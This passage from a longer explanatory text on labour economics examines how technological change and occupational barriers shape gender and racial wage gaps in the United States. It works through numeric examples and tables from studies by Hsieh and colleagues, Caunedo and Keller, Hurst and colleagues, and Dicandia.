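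Hsieh and colleagues also tried a simpler calculation that leaves this response out. It holds the earnings of women and Black men at their 1960 ratios to white men's and attributes every later improvement in those ratios to falling barriers. By this calculation, the narrowing accounts for 37 percent of the growth in market earnings per person, close to the full model's 38.4 percent. They describe the agreement as a coincidence, because the effects it omits roughly cancel out.

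Changes in unit wages between two dates therefore don't reflect technology alone. If women enter B because the wage penalty falls, and their entry lowers B's unit wage, an economist who attributes every change in unit wages to technology will mistake an effect of more equal treatment for a technological one.

### Removing barriers or equalising them

Some counterfactuals remove a group's barriers, while others only equalize them across occupations. Caunedo and Keller describe their exercise as removing barriers, but it equalizes them by setting each group's penalty in every occupation to the group's average. Whether barriers are removed or equalized doesn't affect output in their model, because a uniform penalty doesn't change which occupation people choose. It does have a large effect on the wage gap.

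In the example with only the penalty, women face a penalty of 0 in A and 20 percent in B. Removing it closes the gap completely under either technology. Equalising it at 10 percent in both occupations puts women in the same jobs as men at 10 percent less pay, a gap of 10.5 log points. This slightly raises the gap before automation, which was 9.9, and lowers the gap after automation, which was 14.3. The result also depends on which average is used, because 39 percent of women work in B before automation. Weighting by where women work therefore gives an average penalty of 7.8 percent, and equalising at that level lowers the gap before automation to 8.1 points.

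Output can also depend on the average barrier when workers decide how much education to get. Hsieh and colleagues show this in a simplified version of their model, where the log of women's output contains two terms for the penalty:

0.115 × log of (1 − average τ) − 0.56 × variance of log (1 − τ) across occupations

A uniform 20 percent penalty makes the second term zero but still lowers women's output by about 2.6 percent, because it gives women less reason to invest in skills. Equalising barriers would not remove this loss.

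The two kinds of counterfactual are therefore hard to compare. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing all the barriers that remained in 2010 would raise output by 9.9 percent. Caunedo and Keller find that unequal barriers, measured in 2000, lowered output by about 4 percent. Caunedo and Keller leave the average barrier in place and do not model education or the choice to take paid work, so the difference between the estimates doesn't show that barriers fell or that one estimate is wrong.

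### Common misreadings

Several mistakes come up when people turn the results into headlines:

- **Calling the interaction "technology" or "discrimination".** With the penalty and barrier frozen, automation widens the gap in the example by 4.5 points. That widening would not have happened without automation, and it would not have happened with equal treatment. "Automation caused all of it, so discrimination caused none" is wrong, and so is the reverse. An accurate statement names the condition: automation widened the gap by 4.5 points, given the penalty and barrier that women faced.
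- **Treating a share above 100 percent as an error.** In the case where the penalty ends after automation, its end accounts for 146 percent of the narrowing. The gap fell by 9.9 points even though automation pushed it up by 4.5, so ending the penalty had to close 14.4.
- **Confusing the incidence of barriers with the wage gap.** The incidence of the penalty is the gap it causes under a given technology. Automation raises it from 9.8 to 14.4 points, or by 47 percent, but the wage gap itself rises by only 4.5 points.
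- **Using the direct effect as a forecast.** The 7.3-point direct effect describes a world in which nobody changes occupation. It may be a fair guide to the year after a machine arrives, but it is a poor guide to the decade after.
- **Taking frozen barriers as evidence that barriers stayed the same.** Freezing them is a choice the economist makes. If automation changes how employers treat women in B, a run with fixed τ and z leaves that effect out.

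## What happens to the gaps when barriers are frozen and only technology changes?

Caunedo and Keller ran this counterfactual on US data. They held the barriers facing women and Black workers at their 2000 levels and changed only the cost of equipment, from its 1984 level to its 2014 level. Cheaper equipment reduced the output lost to the barriers from 4.0 to 3.6 percent. It also increased the part of the wage gaps due to the barriers, by 4.7 percent for gender and 26.7 percent for race.

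Technological change here means that firms get better or cheaper equipment, whether it replaces workers or helps them. The measure is the fall in the user cost of equipment, which is what a firm pays to have a machine for a year, relative to the price of consumer goods. Prices are adjusted for quality, so a computer that does twice as much for the same money counts as half the price. Between 1984 and 2015, the user cost of computers fell by about 14 percent a year, while that of furniture fell by less than 1 percent a year.

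### Who uses which equipment

The study covers eight groups of workers, defined by gender, race (Black or white) and whether they have a four-year degree. It sorts them by occupation, using nine broad categories, and by equipment, using 17 kinds that range from software to medical instruments. The pay and employment data come from a large household survey, but no survey records which machines each worker uses.

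Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, estimate how much of each kind of equipment each occupation uses. They searched the job descriptions in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations for the names of tools, and took the tools of the 2010s from its online successor. A dental assistant's tools, for example, include air compressors, dental cutting instruments and personal computers. They then divided the national stock of each kind of equipment between occupations in proportion to the number of such tools a worker uses, multiplied by the number of workers. For computers, the correlation between their estimates and survey responses on computer use at work is 0.90 in 1984 and 0.96 in 2003. The method counts tools rather than hours of use, so a drill that a worker picks up once a month counts as much as one in constant use.

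Equipment differs between groups because they hold different detailed jobs within each broad occupation. Financial managers and construction inspectors both count as managers, but they work with different equipment. On average across occupations, women with degrees had 30 percent less equipment per worker than men with degrees, while women without degrees had 5 percent less than men without degrees. The cost of equipment also fell by 8.0 percent a year for white male technicians with degrees, compared with 5.5 percent for white female technicians with degrees.

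### Why cheaper equipment helps some occupations and hurts others

A cheaper diagnostic scanner makes a car mechanic more useful, but cheaper word-processing software does part of a typist's job. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour, σ, measures this difference. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of equipment to labour when equipment becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour.

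Cheaper equipment also lowers the price of what an occupation produces, so customers buy more of it. Whether the occupation needs more workers depends on which response is larger, as in Carpena and Galle's formula. Caunedo and Keller put the customers' elasticity at 1.33 for every occupation. If the unit wage stays the same, then

change in labour demand = equipment's share of costs × (σ − 1.33) × change in equipment cost

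Suppose equipment accounts for a quarter of an occupation's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper. Demand for technicians, whose σ is 0.65, rises by 1.7 percent. Demand for precision production workers, such as tool sharpeners, falls by 1.8 percent because their σ is 2.06.

The estimates for all nine occupations are below. The right-hand column, from Caunedo and colleagues, allows the unit wage to respond.

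| Occupation | σ | Yearly fall in equipment cost, white men with degrees | Change in employment when equipment costs 1% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 0.65 | 8.0% | +0.04% |
| Mechanics and transport | 0.73 | 4.3% | +0.06% |
| Professionals | 0.86 | 6.2% | +0.01% |
| Managers | 0.93 | 8.4% | +0.01% |
| Low-skilled services | 1.32 | 6.4% | 0.00% |
| Sales | 1.38 | 9.4% | 0.00% |
| Machine operators | 1.41 | 5.3% | 0.00% |
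| Precision production | 2.06 | 6.7% | −0.04% |
| Administrative services | 2.18 | 9.7% | −0.02% |

The changes in employment are small because workers in the model respond little to pay. A 1 percent rise in an occupation's unit wage attracts only 0.3 percent more labour, so a change in demand mostly changes the unit wage. For mechanics, a 1 percent fall in equipment cost raises the unit wage by about 0.2 percent.

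To estimate σ, Caunedo and colleagues tracked how each occupation's ratio of equipment to labour moved with their relative price over 32 years. Wages also rise when firms want more workers, which would distort the estimate. For most occupations they therefore used only the changes in relative price predicted by the number of births 16 years earlier, which affects the supply of workers but not firms' demand for them. Births predicted little of the change in relative price for mechanics and low-skilled services, so for those they used export booms that drew workers into other occupations. Of the nine estimates, only those for technicians, sales, administrative services and precision production differ significantly from 1.

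### How the barriers follow from people's choices

Caunedo and Keller use the Roy model with Fréchet talent, but with a single barrier, τ, for each group in each occupation. They assume that white men face no barriers and that people with the same schooling have the same spread of talent, whatever their gender or race. They then calculate each barrier with the earlier formula, comparing the group's average pay and its share in the occupation with those of white men with the same schooling.

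They set θ, the measure of how alike workers are in talent, at 1.3, based on the spread of pay among similar workers.

Suppose that 79 percent of white men without degrees are mechanics and 21 percent work in offices, while for women the shares are 16 and 84 percent. Women earn 20 percent less on average. The formula gives 1 − τ of 0.23 for mechanics and 2.32 for office work. Taken literally, this means women receive 23 percent of the value of their work in a garage and more than twice its value in an office. No employer pays clerks more than twice the value of their work, so the office figure stands for everything that draws women into offices or keeps men out of them. The results depend heavily on θ. If θ were 2, as Hsieh and colleagues assumed, the barrier in the garage would fall from 77 to 64 percent and women's premium in the office from 132 to 60 percent.

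In the real data, women's barriers are highest in mechanics, transport and precision production, and lowest in administrative work. Black men's barriers tend to rise with the skill an occupation requires, and are highest for managers, professionals and sales workers. The spread of barriers across jobs, which pushes people into the wrong jobs, fell by a third between 1984 and 2014. It fell by 62 percent for Black men, 35 percent for white women and 16 percent for Black women, but rose by 11 percent for Black women without degrees.

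About 38 percent of this spread is within the nine occupations. If female managers use less workshop machinery than male managers, the calculation assigns them a higher barrier to managing with machinery. Such a barrier might exist because garages are less willing than coffee shops to put a woman in charge.

### What cheaper equipment did under the barriers of 2000

In their main exercise, Caunedo and Keller kept the economy as it was in 2000, including its barriers, workforce and patterns of demand, and changed only equipment costs, using those of each year from 1984 to 2014. For each year's costs, they compared that economy with one in which every group's barriers equal the group's average. The difference is the incidence of the barriers. In the table below, output losses are percentages of output per worker, and the other columns are points of the wage gap.

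| Whose barriers | Output loss, 1984 costs | Output loss, 2014 costs | Gender gap, 1984 costs | Gender gap, 2014 costs | Racial gap, 1984 costs | Racial gap, 2014 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 4.00 | 3.63 | 58.3 | 61.0 | 18.6 | 23.5 |
| White women | 3.23 | 2.96 | 53.6 | 54.6 | −20.8 | −24.4 |
| Black women | 0.68 | 0.60 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Black men | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

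A minus sign means the barriers narrow the gap. For example, white women's barriers narrow the racial gap because they lower white workers' average pay.

The 58 and 61 points are a poor guide to how much of the gender gap comes from barriers. Both are far larger than the gap itself, since men's average hourly pay was about 38 points above women's in 1984 and 18 points above it in 2014. The averaging probably explains this. In the example of the garage and the office, the average of 0.23 and 2.32 is 1.28. If women's barriers were equalised at that average, women in both places would be paid 28 percent more than the value of their work, and they would go from earning 20 percent less than men to earning 28 percent more.

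The change in incidence from one year's technology to another is more reliable. With equal barriers, a group's pay is a fixed multiple of the pay of white men with the same schooling, whatever equipment costs, so cheaper equipment can change the gap among these workers only in the run with unequal barriers. The increase in incidence is therefore roughly the amount by which equipment widened the gap among workers with the same schooling, which is 2.7 points for gender and 5.0 for race. The racial effect is almost six times as large as the gender effect in percentages, but less than twice as large in points. Cheaper equipment probably widened the racial gap by more than 5 points in total, because it also raised the pay of graduates, and white workers are more likely than Black workers to have degrees.

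### Why output and equality move in opposite directions

Take a woman who would make a good mechanic but works as a clerk because garages will not hire her. Cheaper equipment raises the hourly value of a mechanic's work more than that of a clerk's. Offices also respond to cheaper software by buying much more of it, so the clerk works with more equipment than before:

| Per hour | Mechanic | Clerk | Difference |
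|---|---|---|---|
| Before: pay | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| Before: equipment | $5 | $5 | |
| Before: output | $35 | $30 | $5 |
| After: pay | $33 | $26 | $7 |
| After: equipment | $5 | $9 | |
| After: output | $38 | $35 | $3 |

Keeping her out of the garage now costs the economy $3 an hour instead of $5, but it costs her $7 instead of $5. Output and pay would move together if equipment took the same share of output in every occupation. They diverge here because equipment replaces clerks easily and mechanics hardly at all.

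Caunedo and Keller tested this by giving every occupation the same elasticity (σ = 0.81), and all the main results reversed. Cheaper equipment increased the output loss from barriers by 3.6 percent, and reduced the parts of the gender and racial gaps due to barriers by 24.7 and 9.4 percent. Removing the differences in barriers within the nine occupations mattered less. Output losses still fell, by 2.6 percent instead of 9.1, and the gaps still widened. The main results therefore depend on the differences between nine estimated elasticities, some of which are imprecise.

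The smaller output loss also overstates the gain, because output in the model includes what firms spend on equipment. In the example, the clerk's extra $4 of equipment closes most of the difference in output, but after subtracting that $4, the hour in the wrong job costs the economy $7, up from $5. Part of the fall from 4.0 to 3.6 percent may also come from extra spending on equipment.

### Why the groups fare differently

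White women's barriers reduce output the most, because white women far outnumber Black women and their barriers vary much more between jobs than Black men's. Cheaper equipment drew women towards managerial and professional work and reduced the demand for precision production, where their barriers are among the highest. As a result, barriers kept fewer women in the wrong job. But the equipment also raised unit wages for mechanics, drivers and managers. Women without degrees lose the most pay, because they face high barriers to working as mechanics and drivers, jobs in which people with their level of schooling are relatively productive. Women with degrees lose pay mainly because of barriers to management, and their low barriers in the professions offset part of the loss.

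For Black men, barriers are highest in the skilled occupations that equipment favours, so they moved towards technical, mechanical and transport jobs instead. The output loss from their barriers rose by 3 percent, but remained tiny, at roughly 0.10 to 0.11 percent of output. The effect on pay is more important. Barriers facing Black men added 7.2 points to the racial pay gap at 1984 equipment costs and 9.0 points at 2014 costs.

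Black women's barriers account for much more of the racial gap than Black men's, and their contribution rose the most, from 36.6 to 43.0 points. As equipment became cheaper, Black and white women's barriers both reduced output by less. But the part of the gender gap due to Black women's barriers grew by 31 percent, compared with 2 percent for white women's.

The results differed when Caunedo and Keller held equipment costs fixed and changed only the demand for occupations, as when an ageing population needs more carers. Output losses from barriers rose by 6.9 percent, but the part of the gender gap due to barriers fell by 5.4 percent. The change in demand raised unit wages in low-skilled services and machine operation and lowered them for managers and professionals. The part of the racial gap due to barriers still rose by 13.1 percent.

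### How much technology did in total

In an October 2021 draft of the paper, Caunedo and Keller split the actual change in each gap between 1984 and 2014 as follows, in percentage points. The bottom row is the top row minus the middle two.

| | Gender gap | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −19.4 | −9.2 |
| Cheaper equipment | +6.7 | +3.7 |
| Changes in barriers | −4.2 | −5.2 |
| Everything else | −21.9 | −7.7 |

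Equipment and barriers together would have widened the gender gap slightly, so its large fall had other causes, including shifts in demand and schooling. Lowering barriers for one group can also widen a different gap. Falling barriers for women narrowed the gender gap by 4.8 points, but falling barriers for Black men widened it by 0.8 points by raising men's average pay. Likewise, falling barriers for white women widened the racial gap by 1.8 points.

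Equipment has a still larger effect on the gender gap in the 2023 article by Caunedo and colleagues, which divides workers by age instead of race. Cheaper equipment alone widened the gap by 17.5 points between 1984 and 2015, while the actual gap narrowed by 28 points. Caunedo and colleagues averaged over the order in which they changed the forces because that order affects the result. Cheaper equipment widened the gender gap in all three calculations, but the estimates range from about 3 points to over 17, so only the direction is fairly safe, and even that depends on σ differing between occupations. With the same σ everywhere, the widening in the 2023 article shrinks to 1.2 points, and the part of the gap due to barriers falls in the 2022 exercise.

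Computers played little part in this. Taken one at a time, cheaper computers and communication equipment each widened the gender gap by 0.2 points, and cheaper software narrowed it by 0.3 points.

### A forecast for 2015 to 2024

Equipment prices are public and fairly steady, so Caunedo and Keller used them to forecast wage gaps. Starting from the 2014 economy, they let equipment costs fall for another ten years at the average rate of the previous ten. The racial gap would widen by 0.07 points a year, or about 0.7 over the decade. The gender gap would widen by 0.12 or 0.14 points a year (the abstract and main text differ), or about 1.2 to 1.4 over the decade. Graduates' pay relative to other workers' would rise by 0.24 points a year.

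They first tested the method on the past, starting from 2004 and using the equipment costs that actually followed:

| Yearly change, 2004 to 2014 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | +0.44 | −0.27 |
| Racial gap | +0.18 | −0.09 |
| Pay of graduates relative to others | +0.51 | −0.12 |

The paper calls equipment costs a strong predictor of the gaps because the model reproduces the slowdowns in the growth of graduates' relative pay and in the closing of the racial gap. That is generous, since all three predictions have the wrong sign. The paper attributes the failure on gender to white women without degrees, who in the model lose from the rising pay of mechanics and drivers.

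Models of this type commonly make this error on graduates' pay. Baksy (2024), in *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand*, notes that equipment kept getting cheaper after 2000 while graduates' relative pay grew more slowly, and argues that graduates had become so expensive that firms adopted technologies that needed fewer of them. If so, a forecast that extends the old relationship between equipment and pay will overstate the gains in skilled occupations, where Black men and women with degrees face high barriers.

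Official figures for the following decade do not show the gender gap widening as forecast. On Census Bureau data, women who worked full-time all year earned about 79 percent of what men did in 2014. Jezebel's *New Census Data Reveals America’s Wage Gap Is Getting Worse* gives the ratio as 84 percent in 2022, 82.7 percent in 2023 and 80.9 percent in 2024. The gap therefore widened in the last two years but was still about 2 points narrower in 2024 than in 2014. The gap in median weekly pay for full-time workers hardly changed. Women earned about 82.5 percent as much as men in 2014, 82.7 percent in 2024 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026), 82.1 percent in 2025.

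This is a rough check. The forecast concerns average hourly pay, while the official figures are medians of weekly or annual pay. The Institute for Women's Policy Research's *Women's Median Earnings as a Percent of Men's, 1960–2019* (2020) notes that the Census Bureau has changed how it collects and processes earnings data since 2014, which affects comparisons over the decade. The Census ratio also fell by 1.8 points between 2023 and 2024, a larger change than the forecast for the whole decade. The forecast for race, 0.7 points over the decade, is too small to test against figures this noisy.

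The forecast also assumes that equipment gets cheaper while barriers, schooling and demand stay as they were in 2014. A narrower gap therefore does not refute it, because other changes may have narrowed the gap by more than cheaper equipment widened it. The same caveat applies to the test on 2004 to 2014. But the method got the direction of the gender gap wrong in both decades, so it is of little use for predicting that gap, even if it is right about the contribution of technology.

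### One barrier for many causes

Caunedo and Keller list employers' prejudice, attitudes towards working women and physical strength as parts of the single barrier τ, and say that strength may be one reason why white women's barriers reduce output so much. Women's barriers are highest in mechanics, transport and precision production, where strength has mattered most. If part of the barrier is a difference in strength, a law could not remove that part, and the 4 percent output loss overstates the gain from fairer treatment.

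In the 2023 article, Caunedo and colleagues start from much the same facts, including how few women are mechanics, but attribute them to women being less productive in those jobs instead of to barriers. The effect of technology is nearly identical, with equipment raising the unit wages of mechanics, drivers and managers, and women gaining less. Wages and employment shares alone cannot show whether the cause is unequal treatment or unequal productivity.

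Even if talent depends only on schooling, as the 2022 paper assumes, equipment may change who is good at what. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model this for artificial intelligence, with workers' relative strengths shifting as it speeds up, simplifies or automates tasks. The 2022 paper's method would count such a shift in women's favour as a fall in their barriers, so the counterfactual with frozen barriers would leave it out of technology's effect.

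Caunedo and Keller's model also has no separate term for non-pecuniary barriers. They cite the output results of Hsieh and colleagues and argue that preferences and barriers affect earnings "in the same manner". That is wrong for wage gaps whenever workers choose occupations by talent, as the example of law and teaching showed. If women avoid garages mainly because of hostility, the model overstates how much falling equipment prices widened the gender pay gap. It also omits the loss of satisfaction, which does not show up in wages.

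The model takes the numbers of working women and graduates from the data, so it leaves out any effect of equipment on people's decisions to take paid work or go to college. Caunedo and Keller argue that this makes their estimate for output a lower bound. Cheaper equipment raises pay in skilled jobs, which should draw more women into paid work and more people into college, and household appliances save time at home. This is plausible for output, but the effect on the wage gap could go either way, because the women who join may earn less than those already working, while the extra graduates earn more.

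Caunedo and Keller attribute about 6 percent of growth in output per worker between 1984 and 2014 to falling barriers, while Hsieh and colleagues attributed 41.5 percent of growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010 to them. Part of the difference may arise because Caunedo and Keller count only the narrowing of differences in barriers between occupations, not the fall in the average barrier. Their period also misses the steep falls of the 1960s and 1970s. Including equipment matters less, since the share would be 6.7 percent without it.

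## Did technology stop the Black-white wage gap from closing after 1980?

In 1960, Black men in the United States earned about 40 log points less per hour than white men with the same education. The gap had fallen to about 20 log points by 1980 and was still about 20 in 2018. Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu (2024) report these figures in *Task-Based Discrimination*, where they try to explain why the gap stopped closing while two of its likely causes, racial prejudice and the gap in test scores, kept shrinking. In the 1970s, more than half of white Southerners and about 30 percent of white people elsewhere told a national survey that they opposed interracial marriage. By the early 2000s, the shares were about 20 and 10 percent. The gap in test scores between young Black and white men narrowed from 1.17 standard deviations in a survey that began in 1979 to 0.96 in one that began in 1997.

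Black men may have moved up the pay ranking while the differences in pay between ranks widened. Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt (2025), in *Racial Inequality in the Labor Market*, split changes in a racial pay gap into positional and distributional change. Positional change is the movement of Black workers up or down the pay ranking, for example when less discrimination lets them move up. Distributional change is a change in what each rank pays, whoever holds it. Suppose the median Black man earns as much as a white man at the 25th percentile. If pay at the 25th percentile then falls 10 log points further behind pay at the median, the racial gap at the median grows by 10 log points, even though nobody treats Black men any worse. Technology can cause distributional change, but so can trade, weaker unions or a lower minimum wage.

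### Pay for tasks and barriers to tasks

Hurst and colleagues looked for technology in the prices of tasks. They scored more than 300 occupations on four kinds:

- **Abstract** tasks involve solving problems and managing people, as engineers and doctors do.
- **Routine** tasks require precision or repetition, as in the work of bank tellers and machinists.
- **Manual** tasks need coordination of eye, hand and foot, as driving a truck does.
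- **Contact** tasks involve dealing with co-workers, customers or the public.

The scores are in standard deviations from the average occupation. Civil engineers score 2.3 for Abstract tasks and 0.1 for Contact tasks, while shop assistants score −0.6 and 1.7.

Hurst and colleagues added the new Contact measure because Becker's theory implies that prejudice among customers and co-workers should do the most harm in jobs that involve a lot of dealing with people. In 1960, 2 percent of Black male graduates and 12 percent of white ones worked in sales. By 2018 the share was about 10 percent for both. In engineering, the 1960 shares were 3 and 14 percent, and white graduates are still twice as likely as Black graduates to be engineers. Across the whole economy, Black men's jobs in 1960 required 0.21 standard deviations less Contact work and 0.25 less Abstract work than those of white men of the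 same age and education. By 2018 the Contact gap had almost vanished, but the Abstract gap had hardly changed.

In the model, a worker's log pay in an occupation is

log pay = base pay + A + sum over tasks of β × m × (φ + η + δ)

Here β is the price of a task, m is how much of it the occupation requires, and φ is the worker's talent for it. The remaining terms are zero for white men and usually negative for Black men:

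- η is the average skill gap in the task, which Hurst and colleagues attribute to past and present discrimination, for example in schools.
- δ is pay discrimination, which has the same effect as an employer underrating a Black man's skill at the task.
- A is a general barrier that lowers Black men's pay by the same proportion in every job.

The non-pecuniary barrier, γ, represents hostile customers and co-workers, or employers who refuse to hire Black men for such work. It is not part of pay. Each worker picks the occupation with the best combination of pay, these barriers and personal taste.

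Here the penalty grows with the price of the task, whereas in the earlier Roy models the penalty τ was a fixed share of the value of the work. Suppose a job requires one unit of Abstract work and the employer pays a Black man as if his Abstract skill were 0.2 lower than it is. He loses 15 log points at the 1980 price of 0.75 and 20 at the 2018 price of 1.02, although the employer is no more prejudiced. A skill gap of the same size would lower his wage by the same amount. If technology raises the price of Abstract work, the racial gap therefore widens because Black men are less likely to hold the jobs whose pay rises, and those who do hold them gain less.

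### Contact tasks as a gauge of discrimination

Hurst and colleagues estimated the model on census data for US-born men aged 25 to 54. They inferred task prices from white men's pay and occupations. The price of Abstract tasks rose from 0.69 in 1960 to 0.75 in 1980 and 1.02 in 2018, while the prices of Contact and Routine tasks changed little. They then inferred the total barrier in each task, η + δ + γ, from differences between Black and white men's occupations.

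To split this total, Hurst and colleagues compared how steeply pay rises with a job's task content for Black and white men. A skill gap or pay discrimination should make the slope flatter for Black men, while a hostile workplace should not. The slopes are nearly equal for both Contact and Abstract tasks, but selection can hide a penalty because barriers keep out all but the most talented Black men. In their model, Black men in 1960 had 0.18 standard deviations more Abstract talent (φ) than white men in the same occupation, but only 0.04 more Contact talent. They conclude that selection hides a large pay-related barrier in Abstract work, and that the Contact barrier was almost entirely non-pecuniary, meaning that Black men had trouble getting or tolerating Contact jobs but those who held them earned about as much as white men with the same skills.

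The slopes look similar in the raw data, so this contrast between the two tasks comes almost entirely from the model's correction for selection. Evidence from outside the model is more persuasive. In 1980, Contact gaps were larger in states where white residents expressed more racial prejudice in surveys. The survey index accounts for 44 percent of the variation between states in Contact gaps, but only 6 percent in Abstract gaps. The Contact gap was also much larger in the South than elsewhere in 1960, and it later narrowed more there. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent fictitious job applications to large employers and found that the gap in call-backs between Black-sounding and white-sounding names was largest for jobs that involve customers.

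This evidence shows that the Contact gap tracks prejudice, but it doesn't show whose prejudice it is. An employer who dislikes Black workers and one who expects customers to dislike them would both keep Black men out of sales.

### Test scores and the Abstract barrier

Hurst and colleagues used the two youth surveys, which tested teenagers and followed them into work, to separate the skill gap η from pay discrimination δ in Abstract work. Among white men, high scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test predicted working in Abstract jobs, and sociability predicted working in Contact jobs. Hurst and colleagues used white men's average scores in 66 occupations to work out how scores convert into the model's units of skill, then applied the same conversion to the score gap between Black and white men. The result is η, and the rest of the pay-related barrier is δ.

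By this method, a skill gap accounts for about half of the Abstract barrier. Skill explains very little of the Contact barrier, because young Black men scored only 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations below white men on the surveys' measures of sociability.

The conversion assumes that a given test score means the same for Black and white men. Economists have debated this for decades, as Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt recount. In 1996, Derek Neal and William Johnson found that controlling for the test sharply reduced the wage gap among men and left it statistically insignificant. Later studies that also controlled for schooling found significant gaps again. If Black men have more schooling than white men with the same score, equal pay between them hides a wage penalty. The half that Hurst and colleagues attribute to skill could therefore be too high. They also stress that the skill gap is itself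 a product of discrimination, which makes their estimate of discrimination a lower bound.

### Task prices and barriers from 1960 to 2018

In their counterfactuals, Hurst and colleagues moved all the forces in the model together along their estimated paths from one census to the next in small steps. They added up how much each force changed the wage gap at each step, so they did not have to choose which force changes first, although the results still depend on the path.

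| Contribution to the racial wage gap, log points | 1960–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in task prices | about 0 | +7.0 |
| Changes in barriers facing Black men | −20 | −5.4 |

If task prices had stayed at their 1980 level, the gap would have fallen from 22.9 log points in 1980 to about 17.5 in 2018. The rising price of Abstract work accounts for essentially all of the 7 points that changing task prices added to the gap. About 45 percent of the effect is because Black men held fewer Abstract jobs, 37 percent is because they gained less within those jobs, and the remaining 18 percent comes from workers changing occupation. The higher price also drew white men into Abstract jobs faster, which explains why Black men fell slightly further behind in those jobs after 1980 even though the barrier itself shrank a little.

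Two simpler calculations support the result. In the first, Hurst and colleagues predicted both Black and white men's pay from what white men earned for each task and level of education, which excludes any difference in how employers pay the two groups. The predicted gap grew by about 5 log points between 1980 and 2018. With task prices fixed at 1980 levels, it stayed flat, and with the returns to education fixed as well, it narrowed by about 3. Rising pay for education therefore had a separate effect, roughly similar in size to that of task prices. The model's 7 points exclude this effect because Hurst and colleagues compared men with the same education.

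The second calculation follows individual men in the youth surveys. The racial gap narrowed by a statistically insignificant 4 log points between the 1980s and the 2010s. When Hurst and colleagues allowed the pay for each task to change over time, the gap narrowed by 9 log points.

The model also fits a regional pattern. Between 1980 and 2018, the racial wage gap narrowed by about 1 log point in the South and widened by about 7 elsewhere. In the model, task prices are the same everywhere, but barriers kept falling in the South, where prejudice had been strongest, and had little room left to fall elsewhere.

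The 5.4-point narrowing that technology supposedly masked does not isolate the effect of falling discrimination. Almost all of it comes from the general barrier A, which is the part of the wage gap that the task-specific barriers do not explain. This residual includes discrimination unrelated to particular tasks, but also school quality, unions and the minimum wage. The fall in the Contact barrier is the best-documented decline in discrimination, but it did little for pay because that barrier was non-pecuniary. It is still plausible that falling discrimination would have narrowed the gap after 1980 without the effect of technology.

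The same residual accounts for 9 of the 20 points between 1960 and 1980. Hurst and colleagues count a higher minimum wage as a change in the barriers facing Black men, because it falls into A. Bayer, Charles and Derenoncourt would count it as distributional, because it helps low-paid white men as much as low-paid Black men. The share of progress that economists attribute to race-neutral forces therefore depends partly on how they classify the minimum wage.

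### Why Black men moved into routine jobs

Dicandia studies men lower down the pay scale, in routine jobs, between 1980 and 2000. An occupation counts as routine-intensive if it is in the top third on an index that rises with routine content and falls with abstract and manual content. The highest scorers include secretaries, bank tellers, cashiers, butchers and payroll clerks. The share of Black men working in routine-intensive jobs rose, while the share of white men fell from 23 to 19 percent. Economists had expected computers to push both groups out.

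The share of Black men in routine work rose at every age, most among the young, while the share of white men fell at every age, most among the old. The rise came from men with a high school diploma or less. Among men with some college education, both Black and white men left routine jobs, though at different rates.

To find out what this did to pay, Dicandia decomposed the racial gap at each percentile of the wage distribution. Each worker gets a score for how much he pulls a given percentile up or down. Because these scores average to the percentile itself, regressions of the scores on education, occupation and other characteristics can split the gap at that percentile the way the Oaxaca-Blinder formula splits the gap in average pay.

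Between 1980 and 2000, the wage gap between Black and white men narrowed in the lower half of the wage distribution, widened in the upper half and hardly changed at the median. Pay became more equal between Black and white men with the same characteristics over most of the distribution, which narrowed the gap. Changes in those characteristics, and in what white men earned for them, widened it, mainly through occupation. Education narrowed the gap in the lower half, as Black men caught up in schooling, but widened it in the upper half, where white men pulled further ahead in college degrees.

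Dicandia then compared 722 local labour markets. In the third with the most routine jobs in 1980, the racial gap narrowed only for the lowest-paid 40 percent of men, compared with the lowest-paid 60 percent in the others. This fits the idea that computers slowed convergence, but the places differed in other ways. If the less exposed areas were more often in the South, the comparison would also reflect the South's faster fall in discrimination.

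In the usual model of computers and routine work, machines replace workers, and no group moves into the shrinking jobs. Dicandia instead assumes that technology makes pay in routine jobs depend less on ability. Typesetting, for example, required highly skilled typographers until desktop publishing software let less skilled workers do it. In Dicandia's model, employers also judge Black workers' ability less precisely than white workers'.

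In the earlier example of statistical discrimination, average ability is 100 in both groups, but employers receive noisier signals of Black men's ability. If ability has a standard deviation of 15, employers' estimates have a standard deviation of 13.4 for white men and 9.5 for Black men.

Manual jobs pay $20 an hour regardless of ability. Routine jobs pay men 50 cents an hour more than that for each point of estimated ability above 98, and abstract jobs pay the most above 118. New software then cuts the routine rate to 40 cents a point but raises routine pay for less able men. Routine jobs now pay more than manual ones above 96, and abstract jobs pay more than routine ones above 113.

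| Percent of each group | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| In routine jobs before | 46.9 | 55.5 |
| Leave for abstract jobs | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Arrive from manual jobs | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| In routine jobs after | 45.1 | 57.8 |

Employers' estimates of Black men's ability bunch around 100, so many Black men are just below the threshold for routine work and few are just below the threshold for abstract work. When both thresholds fall, more Black men enter routine jobs than leave them for abstract ones, and the reverse happens for white men.

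With other thresholds, both groups could move the same way. Dicandia derives the conditions for the pattern but does not estimate the model, so the model is only a possible explanation. The model also predicts that more white men than Black men work in manual jobs, the opposite of what the data show. Dicandia suggests that this prediction would change if Black men had lower average ability because discrimination gave them less reason to invest in skills.

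The mechanism explains which jobs Black men moved into better than it explains their pay. In the example, the racial gap in average pay falls slightly, from 3.7 to 3.4 log points, because pay in the most common kind of job now depends less on employers' estimates. Something else has to widen the gap, and the obvious candidate is the rising price of abstract work, which Dicandia notes the model could include.

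Falling barriers could also explain the movement into routine jobs. Dicandia classifies cashiers and bank tellers as routine workers, but they also deal with customers all day. If employers became more willing to hire Black men to serve customers, as the closing Contact gap suggests, the share of Black men in these jobs would have risen even without computers. That share was already rising slightly before 1980.

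### A century of tasks

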